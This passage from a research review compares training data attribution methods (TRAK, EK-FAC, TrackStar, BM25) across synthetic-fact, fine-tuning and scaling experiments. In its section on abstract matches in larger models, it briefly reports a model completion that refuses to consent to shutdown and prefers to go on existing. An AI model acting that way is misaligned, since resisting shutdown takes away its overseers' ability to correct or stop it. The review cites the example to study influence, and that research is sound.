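The researchers varied the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50. For the functions, they also made versions of the data that paired each real document with one distractor, a single line such as "The output of g2(41) is v2". The distractor has the same form as the query and ends in the right answer, but it describes a different function.

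The models mostly learned the facts. Without distractors, accuracy on the functions averaged 89% with one document per fact and reached 100% with five or more. On the sorting rules, where guessing would score 50%, accuracy rose from 69% with three documents to 96% with fifty.

Yu and colleagues measured each method by recall@N. If N documents teach a fact, recall@N is the share of them that the method ranks in its top N. This is stricter than recall@10 in the TrackStar experiment, which required only one entailing passage in the top ten.

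### Where the standard scores failed

These are the results for the functions, with 50 facts in the training data:

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 50 documents, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

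On the sorting rules, no gradient method scored above 0.32, while BM25 scored 1.00 throughout. Both tasks were easy for BM25 because only the documents about f2 contain the name "f2", and each sorting rule has its own set of property words. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for benchmarks without such a shortcut.

The TrackStar result comes from a reduced version that omits the division by √V and the mixed R correction. Compression also explains much of TRAK's decline. The version in the table compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers, as Park and colleagues did. With 126,976 numbers per gradient, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51.

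The number of passes over the training data also changed from left to right in the table. To keep the amount of training roughly constant, the researchers used 200 passes with one document per fact and only 4 with fifty. Each fact therefore appeared about 200 times during training in every case, but each document appeared much less often when there were many.

A method that misses a document has failed to find the source of the fact, but it may still have estimated influence correctly. A distractor that ends in "v2" after the query's wording may make the model more likely to answer "v2". Documents about other functions may also help, by teaching the model what sort of token belongs in the answer. In the models that Yu and colleagues inspected, every error on the function task was a function's name, not a wrong answer token. Measuring how much the distractors contributed would require removing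 them and retraining, but Yu and colleagues ran their removal tests only on FTRACE-TREX.

### Confident tokens count for too little

One cause of the failures is saturation. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. TRAK starts from a different quantity, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The gradients of the two losses are

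∇(−log p) = −∇p / p

∇(−log(p/(1 − p))) = −∇p / (p(1 − p))

so the cross-entropy gradient equals (1 − p) times the log-odds gradient. The two point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident. The factor is 0.5 for a token with p = 0.5 and 0.01 for a token with p = 0.99, so the second token counts fifty times less. By the end of fine-tuning, the model predicts "v2" with great confidence in the documents about f2. The very tokens that state the fact then contribute almost nothing to the document's score.

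The first change is to use log-odds gradients for the training documents. TRAK already does this, but it also weights each document by a confidence factor of 1 − p. The model had memorized the real documents, so their factor was 0.007 to 0.009, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, which the model predicted less well. The distractors therefore got about twenty times as much weight, and TRAK ranked one of them first for every query.

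### A few relevant tokens in a long document

The other cause, which Yu and colleagues call dilution, comes from averaging scores over all the tokens in a document. Suppose that in a document of 200 tokens, 4 tokens score 1 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.02. A second document scores 0.05 on every token, so it ranks higher, although none of its tokens scores high. The second change is to average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The first document then scores 0.4 and the second still scores 0.05.

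Averaging also favors short texts. A distractor has about 12 tokens, while a real document has about 240. With log-odds gradients, averaging the token scores gave the plain dot product a recall of 0.05 on the data with distractors, while summing them gave 0.85. Short fragments also ranked high in the Copenhagen experiment, though there the cause was probably the scaling of gradients to equal length.

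Changing the loss from cross-entropy to log-odds raised the rank of one document about a sorting rule from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500. The document's highest-scoring tokens changed from the names of items to the words for the outcome, "Cedar" and "Birch".

### How much the two changes recovered

The table gives recall averaged over different numbers of documents per fact, first with each method's standard score and then with both changes.

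| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| BM25 (unchanged) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Across all datasets, the average gain for the six methods that allow both changes ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the dot product. On the functions without distractors, changing the loss alone was nearly enough, raising recall to 0.99 for the dot product and 1.00 for EK-FAC. On the sorting rules, it gave most of the gain for most methods. With distractors, most methods needed both changes. In one model with distractors and fifty documents per fact, the dot product's recall rose from 0.01 to 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, to 0.35 with only the log-odds gradients,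 and to 1.00 with both.

For the functions, nearly all of the gap between the documents that state the fact and those ranked highest was measurement error. The gradients contained enough information to find the sources, even without correcting for curvature. TrackStar still did badly with distractors. Yu and colleagues expect that scaling gradients to the same norm gives short texts extra weight, and that choosing the top tokens doesn't undo this, but they haven't confirmed it.

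The results for the sorting rules are less clear. Even the best corrected method missed almost half of the documents. All 50 rules share the same two answers, so a document stating that a certain kind of fruit goes to Birch might also make the model slightly more likely to output "Birch" for luggage. Some of the remaining misses could reflect this real influence rather than measurement error.

### Real facts again: the removal test on FTRACE-TREX

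Invented facts can't show how large the gap is for real ones, so Yu and colleagues also repeated the 2023 removal test on FTRACE-TREX. For each method, they removed 11,522 training examples, the number labelled as stating one of the 50 chosen facts, and then retrained. They did eight runs for each gradient method and three for BM25 and for the labelled examples. They measured every fall against models retrained with nothing removed.

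| Examples removed | Fall on the 50 facts (points) | Share of labelled examples removed | Fall on other facts with the same relations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, as published | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, both changes | 46 | 28% | 13.9 |
| Dot product, as published | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Dot product, both changes | 23 | 18% | 7.7 |
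| BM25's choices | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| All labelled examples | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

The two versions of TRAK differ only in that the second omits the confidence factor. Most of EK-FAC's gain also came from the change of loss, since log-odds gradients alone produced a 44-point fall. Selecting the top tokens made little difference here. FTRACE-TREX examples are single sentences with a gap to fill, so they contain less irrelevant text to dilute a score than a web page would.

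The corrected methods also ranked more of the labelled examples high, so measurement error accounts for some of the gap on real facts too, but not most of it. EK-FAC with both changes removed only 28% of the labelled examples from the training data, while BM25 removed 76%, yet EK-FAC's removals did three times as much damage. If errors in the gradient scores were the main reason for the gap, better scores should have ranked mostly passages that state the facts high.

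The last column shows side effects, which the 2023 test didn't measure. Removing the passages that EK-FAC chose also lowered accuracy by 13.9 points on 5,797 other facts with the same relations, such as other people's citizenship. Accuracy on facts with different relations changed by at most 4 points. Yu and colleagues conclude that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the usual pattern of answers for a relation. That influence is real but isn't specific to the fact in the query. Removing the passages that BM25 chose had a smaller effect that was more specific to the 50 facts, although the figure of 15 points comes from only three runs and has a standard error of 5.

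As in 2023, mT5 may have partly learned these facts in pretraining. But a model can't answer questions about invented functions such as f2 from pretraining or guess the answers from their names.

### Adding a passage now or removing it from the past

Changing the loss also changes what the score estimates. Another training step on a passage would use the cross-entropy gradient, which includes the factor (1 − p). If the model already predicts every token of the passage with 99% confidence, that step will change the model very little, so a low score is correct. The standard score's low weight on confidently predicted tokens is therefore appropriate for estimating the effect of adding a passage now, and the log-odds score should overrate passages the model knows well.

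The removal test differs because it retrains the model, which repeats the whole course of learning. A token that the finished model predicts with probability 0.99 may have started at 0.02 and passed through 0.5, when its factor was still large. Leaving out the factor restores some of the weight the token had then. The larger drops in the removal test are consistent with this explanation.

However, no derivation shows that the corrected score estimates the effect of removal. The log-odds gradients still come from the finished model, and their directions may have changed since the model learned the fact. Yu and colleagues also kept curvature estimates based on the cross-entropy loss, so the two parts of the formula no longer come from the same loss. They first tried TRAK without its confidence factor as an ablation, and adopted the change because it improved the results. Selecting the top ten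 tokens moves the score even further from an influence function, because it ignores every token that makes the answer less likely. The corrected score is best understood as a way to rank passages that has worked in removal tests, and its size has no clear meaning.

One result doesn't quite fit the idea that the correction recovers earlier learning. TracIn adds up gradient similarities from several points in training, so it should be less affected by saturation at the end. But its average recall on the functions was only 0.21 with cross-entropy gradients from eight saved copies of the model, compared with 1.00 with log-odds gradients. However, the researchers saved the first copy an eighth of the way through training, after the loss had already fallen quickly.

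Yu and colleagues didn't run a tail-patch test on the top passages from each version of the ranking. Such a test would show whether the correction makes the ranking worse for choosing passages to add to training.

Chang and colleagues had already tried log-odds gradients in TrackStar and seen almost no effect. MRR was 0.293, compared with 0.295 for the ordinary loss, and the tail-patch score was +0.87% for both. The reason is that they multiplied each token's gradient by (p − 1) to convert the result back into an effect on the loss:

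(p − 1) · ∇log(p/(1 − p)) = −∇p / p = ∇(−log p)

This is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient again, so Chang and colleagues never tested a score without the confidence factor. Their choice was reasonable because they judged their method by the effect of adding a passage, but their result is therefore not evidence against the correction.

### A benchmark where BM25 loses

BM25 isn't always the best retrieval method. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on short factual prompts after consistently swapping some of the answers. In one example, the training data give Canada instead of Italy as the place where the cheese caciocavallo was created. The fine-tuned model then outputs that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada, which isn't in the training data. The task is to find the training examples with the swapped answer.

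Jiao and colleagues also tested the same methods on ordinary facts from FTRACE. The table gives recall@50, the share of relevant training examples that a method ranks in its top fifty. "Gradient cosine" means the similarity of gradients after scaling them to equal length.

| Model | Swapped answers, BM25 | Swapped answers, gradient cosine | FTRACE, BM25 | FTRACE, gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
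| Pythia-1B | 0.305 | 0.493 | 0.780 | 0.226 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.236 | 0.584 | 0.858 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.313 | 0.626 | 0.866 | 0.257 |

Jiao and colleagues designed the swaps to remove the word overlap that helps BM25, which they think makes the comparison fairer. But the swaps also changed what counts as a relevant example. A sentence about the origin of a cheese doesn't entail anything about where Ferrero died, so it could only have influenced the answer by teaching the model to say "Canada" where "Italy" belongs. Jiao and colleagues call the task factual attribution, but it tests whether a method can find the examples that taught the model a pattern. FTRACE tests whether a method can find a statement, so it's unsurprising that a different method does best on each task.

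The result is also weaker evidence about gradients than it seems. For the 8B model, comparing the model's internal vectors without gradients scored 0.625, almost the same as the gradient cosine. The plain gradient dot product scored 0.226, below BM25.

In removal tests, gradient methods did better on both kinds of data. Jiao and colleagues removed each method's top ten examples for each entity and retrained the 8B model. It then gave the swapped answer to 1.0% of the queries when gradient cosine had chosen the examples, and to 27.3% when BM25 had. On FTRACE, the same model got 29.3% of the facts right after the removal of examples chosen by LESS, another gradient method, and 39.3% after the removal of BM25's. LESS had found only 3.6% of the labelled examples in its top fifty. Jiao and colleagues report no run with nothing removed, so chance differences between training runs could explain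 a large part of every fall. This matters less for comparing the methods, because the same shortfall should affect all of them.

### Surface matches, and methods that disagree

A single query can also introduce error, because its gradient reflects its exact wording as well as its meaning. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the query with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as malice. They then used an influence function to estimate how each training example affects activation along that direction. For an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and speech laws, ordinary influence functions gave most weight to themes such as legal terms and tax relief, and the new method to themes such as criminality and conspiracy theories.

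Kowal and colleagues tested this on models fine-tuned on a mix of half harmless and half harmful examples, the latter including bad medical advice. Removing the examples their method ranked highest and retraining reduced harmful behavior more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions. They didn't test facts, and the method may suit facts less well. Many different texts can express malice, but a direction that represents "is in the USA" would probably pick out text about American places in general. That might be right for measuring influence, but it would make the sentence about Carleton harder to find.

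Disagreement between methods is another sign of error, at least when they are meant to estimate the same thing. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models, with 1,000 random training documents for each model. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, separate embedding models or shared words.

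Schoenegger and Roth tested how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods belonged to the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word matching and embedding search. This is another reason to be careful about using word search to pick the candidates for an influence function.

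Gradient methods agreed less than these figures suggest. When Schoenegger and Roth compared full rankings, the correlation between simple gradient similarity and influence functions was negligible. Most of 1,000 random documents have little to do with any one query, so noise may determine much of the order. But agreement among gradient methods wasn't strong even under a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Two methods that estimate the effect of adding or removing a document can't both be right if they rank the documents very differently.

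### What invented facts leave open about pretraining

CATT shows that gradient methods can miss the source of a fact when the gap should be zero. It can't show how much of the gap in a pretrained model comes from the same errors, because a model can guess or infer real facts in ways that mostly aren't possible with invented ones.

The models in CATT were also unusually saturated. Some were trained on each document 200 times, whereas the TrackStar model was trained on C4 for only two passes. A pretrained model probably predicts most of its training passages less confidently, so log-odds gradients may help less with such a model. They could still help with common facts, because these appear in so many passages that the model easily predicts the relevant words even in a passage it was trained on only twice.

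Fine-tuning also damaged the models. Accuracy on the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro fell from 49.5% to 31.5% in a model trained on the functions and to 19.7% in one trained with distractors. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and computed gradients only for the 130 million added weights. Pretraining changes all of a model's weights, and a fact may share them with much other knowledge.

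The searches in CATT were small. The largest set for 50 facts contained 5,000 documents, while C4 has 365 million passages. Among that many candidates, some passages would have ten high-scoring tokens by chance, and keeping only the top tokens could raise their rank. Even at CATT's scale, having more facts seems to make the search harder. With ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall on the sorting rules after both changes fell from 0.78 with 25 rules to 0.56 with 100. The best number of tokens to keep also differed between tasks, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real data provide no known answers for choosing it.

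The change of loss would be easy to try on a full pretraining corpus, because it only requires different gradients. Selecting the top tokens would be much harder, because which tokens score highest depends on the query. A method like TrackStar would have to store a compressed gradient for every token instead of one per passage. The stored gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes, and with an average of about 440 tokens per passage, they would grow to nearly 40,000 terabytes.

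## How the gap changes with model size and training tokens

In the TrackStar experiment, the gap between attribution and influence narrowed as models grew. Chang and colleagues trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same text in the same order. For each model, TrackStar searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of the same 5,415 facts. Its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was higher for larger models and rose during training, which means the sentences it ranked highest stated the fact more often.

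Accuracy on the full set of T-REx prompts also rose with model size, from 16.3% to 28.0% to 32.4%. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact.

TrackStar's curve for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, ends at an MRR of 0.365. BM25 scored 0.592 for every model because it doesn't use the model, so even for the largest one, TrackStar reached only about 60% of BM25's score.

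### What a rising score leaves open

The trend is in TrackStar's rankings, which can improve for reasons unrelated to how a model learns facts. TrackStar's corrections alone raised MRR more than fivefold on a single finished model. Larger or longer-trained models may simply have less noisy gradients. However, TrackStar reduced every model's gradient to the same number of dimensions, so it compressed the largest model's gradient at least fifty times as much as the smallest's. The largest model would probably have scored higher with more dimensions, so the true effect of size may be larger than the graph suggests.

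Larger models get more facts right, but this doesn't seem to explain why their MRR is higher. For the largest model, MRR was 0.358 on facts it got right and 0.379 on facts it got wrong, so whatever raised the score seems to have affected both groups about equally.

Another possibility is that the model had already learned the general patterns. In an invented example, the gradient of the Carleton query has two components. The first pushes the model toward common answers to questions about countries, and the second pushes it toward the right answer for Carleton. The Oberlin sentence has the gradient (1, 0) because it helps only with the common answer, and the Northfield sentence has the gradient (1, 2).

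| Stage of training | Query's gradient | Similarity to Oberlin sentence | Similarity to Northfield sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Late | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0.99 |

The Northfield sentence moves to the top because the model has little left to learn about common answers. The Oberlin sentence may still have done more to teach the model its answer. In a real model the passages' gradients would change too, but MRR could still rise this way even if statements of the fact had contributed little to what the model learned.

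The comparison across sizes also covers only the Wikipedia sentences, which weren't the models' training data, and doesn't include a search of C4. The later part of each curve comes from a second pass over C4, when the model had already trained on every passage. An equal amount of new text might have had a different effect.

Showing whether the influence gap narrows as models grow would require comparing the effects of TrackStar's sentences and the labelled true ones at each model size. Chang and colleagues report this comparison only for the largest model, where TrackStar's sentences raised the right answer's probability 1.7 times as much as the labelled true ones did. This ratio could even grow with size, because it was 2.2 for facts the model got right and 1.3 for facts it got wrong, and a larger model gets more facts right. If a smaller model got 40% of the sample right instead of 71%,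 and otherwise responded to the sentences in the same way, the ratio would be about 1.4. As models grow, TrackStar could therefore get better at finding true statements while the gap widens between the effect of those statements on the model and the larger effect of the other sentences it picks.

A result from fine-tuned models gives some support to the trend in MRR. In the FTRACE tests by Jiao and colleagues, gradient cosine found twice as many relevant examples with the larger Llama model as with the smaller one. But it did nearly as well with Pythia-1B as with the larger Llama, so model family mattered nearly as much as size.

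### More abstract matches in larger models

Grosse and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models are influenced by text that is more abstractly related to their output. This seems at first to contradict the TrackStar result, since a passage that states a fact is a direct source for it.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" applied EK-FAC to pretrained models of different sizes and examined the training sequences that ranked highest for influence on a given completion. In the paper's clearest example, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses and says it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

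For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of words with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in the American colonies, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another was about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing".

For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they have to leave, and the next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. Both sequences shared few words with the exchange, but they were about wanting to go on living or facing a final parting. Grosse and colleagues found the same shift in programming, mathematical reasoning and text in other languages.

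They searched only part of the training data, so they probably missed even more influential sequences. They also didn't retrain any of these models without the sequences they found. As with TrackStar, the larger model's gradients might just be more useful for finding related text.

Despite the shift toward meaning, a sequence had a significant influence only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the completion. When the order was reversed, its influence fell almost to zero. "The USA is home to Carleton College" entails that Carleton is in the USA, but given this finding, it might have almost no influence on the prediction when a prompt names Carleton and asks for the country. If larger models have the same limitation, some of the gap between attribution and influence will remain no matter how well they represent meaning.

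### Why the Command R answer rates don't settle the matter

The gap seems to widen with size in Cohere's models. Ruis and colleagues found the answer in highly ranked training passages for 55% of the factual questions that the 7B model got right, but for only 30% of those that the 35B model got right.

With so few questions, the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also arise because the 35B model's questions were more obscure and the search covered only a sample of the training data. Suppose the sample contained one document in every 200. If 1,000 documents in the full corpus stated an answer, the sample would almost certainly include at least one. If only 100 did, the probability would be about 39%. More obscure questions would therefore lower the answer rate even if both models used their training data in the same way.

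A larger share of the documents known to contain a factual answer ranked near the top for the 35B model, which suggests the opposite trend. But the researchers searched unevenly, so this count isn't reliable evidence of a trend either.

A fair comparison of answer rates would use only the 16 factual questions that both models answered. Ruis and colleagues used shared questions in one comparison of the strength of influence. Factual answers depended more on individual documents than reasoning answers did, and this difference was larger for the 35B model even on the shared questions. They think the larger model may learn more efficiently from its data. The result doesn't show whether the influential documents stated the facts.

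### More training tokens in the Copenhagen experiment

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on four amounts of text, so we can see how the grammar results change as training data increases. They counted how many of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences contained the construction in the query, and the table shows these counts as shares of the top ten. The last column differs from the earlier results because the table covers all the test items, including those that a model got wrong or could still get right without the removed sentences.

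| Construction | 68 million tokens | 130 million | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars | 67% | 76% | 76% | 77% |
| I'm not playing anymore | 23% | 22% | 33% | 31% |
| Which girls ran? | 32% | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| The boy hurt himself | 73% | 74% | 50% | 44% |

With more training data, K-FAC found three of the constructions somewhat more often but "the boy hurt himself" much less often. The model trained on 5.6 billion tokens was also larger than the others, which could explain a change in the last column. Model size can't explain the fall from 74% to 50%, because the two models being compared there had the same number of parameters.

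The high scores for small amounts of data don't mean those models had learned the rule. The model trained on 68 million tokens got 58% of the "himself" items right, when guessing would score 50%. The model trained without the construction did slightly better, at 62%. K-FAC was probably matching the pronoun itself. By 1.3 billion tokens, the model's accuracy was 75%, and more of the top-ranked sentences were merely related ones, such as "the boy hurt his knee". Sindlinger and colleagues connect this to Grosse and colleagues' finding that larger models draw on more abstract patterns. They suggest that "there are few cars" behaves differently because a model can learn it as a fixed pattern of words.

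The researchers don't report how K-FAC's results for facts changed with the amount of training data, but they did repeat the removal of fact-related sentences on a model trained on 1.3 billion tokens of Common Corpus. That model had learned 73 of the 309 facts with enough support in its corpus. When the researchers trained without the sentences, 40 of the 73 (55%) were lost, compared with 46% for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

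If anything, this suggests that direct statements become less necessary as training data increases, but the evidence is weak. The two models were tested on different sets of facts, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. A larger corpus also contains more statements that the filter could have missed.

### How these findings fit together

Most of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different kinds of output. No training passage could entail that an AI system would prefer to continue existing, because this isn't a fact about the world, so the closest sources are texts with a similar theme. The location of Carleton College is a fact, and the passages closest to it in meaning include the ones that state it. A model that responds more to meaning and less to shared words could therefore draw on abstractly related stories for the AI system's preference and on direct statements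 for the college's location.

A passage that states a fact can also be an abstract match for a question, sharing its meaning but few of its words. One document that Ruis and colleagues found for an English question about the world's tallest mountain was a Portuguese news story about a 19-year-old climber, which gives the height of Everest. A passage that repeats the phrase "is located in the following country" about some other college shares more words with the Carleton query but doesn't answer it.

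The grammar results fit the same account. The rule behind "the boy hurt himself" applies to a great many sentences, so a model can learn it from related constructions, whereas very few other sentences help to establish Carleton's location. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions that *Generalization v.s. Memorization* found in larger Pythia models also fits this account.

This account is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. It also leaves out facts that a model can infer. A larger model might be better at inferring a person's native language from their birthplace, so passages about the birthplace could gain influence while direct statements lose it. One could test this by sorting facts by how easy they are to infer, then comparing, at each model size, the effect of adding a true statement with the effect of adding TrackStar's top sentence.

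### Beyond 8 billion parameters and two passes

Some more recent work covers a wider range of model sizes but measures something else. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, studied 18 versions of the Pythia models, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They asked how much a training step on a passage moves the model toward the parameters it will have at the end of training. If a step changes the parameters by Δ, the passages in that step together contribute

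2Δ · (θ* − θ) − |Δ|²

where θ is the current set of parameters and θ* the final one. This is the fall in the squared distance between them. With a single parameter that stands at 0 and will end at 10, a step of +1 reduces the squared distance from 100 to 81, so it contributes 19. A step of −1 contributes −21.

Early in training, literary text moved the models toward their final parameters more than scientific and technical text did. Later this reversed. The pattern was broadly the same across the versions. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, at most about 1% of sampled passages moved the model away from its final parameters during most of the first half of training, compared with 8% to 10% near the end.

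These results show that a passage's effect depends on when the model trains on it, though they aren't about facts. A general change of this kind may partly explain why TrackStar's score rises over training. Nishida and colleagues also mention that the gap between influence and factual attribution narrows with scale, but they are citing Chang and colleagues, not reporting a second measurement.

Chang and colleagues suggest that influential passages may match human intuition even better in newer models. They base that prediction on only three models, and one of their results casts doubt on it. For facts whose entities appear together in at least 10,000 passages of C4, a smaller share of the top passages stated the fact, possibly because of saturation. The OLMo training data that OLMoTrace searches are nearly 30 times as large as C4, so a fact mentioned in 1,000 passages of C4 would be mentioned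 in nearly 30,000 there if it were equally common. If saturation caused the drop, it would affect many more facts in models trained on that much text, and the gap could widen again.
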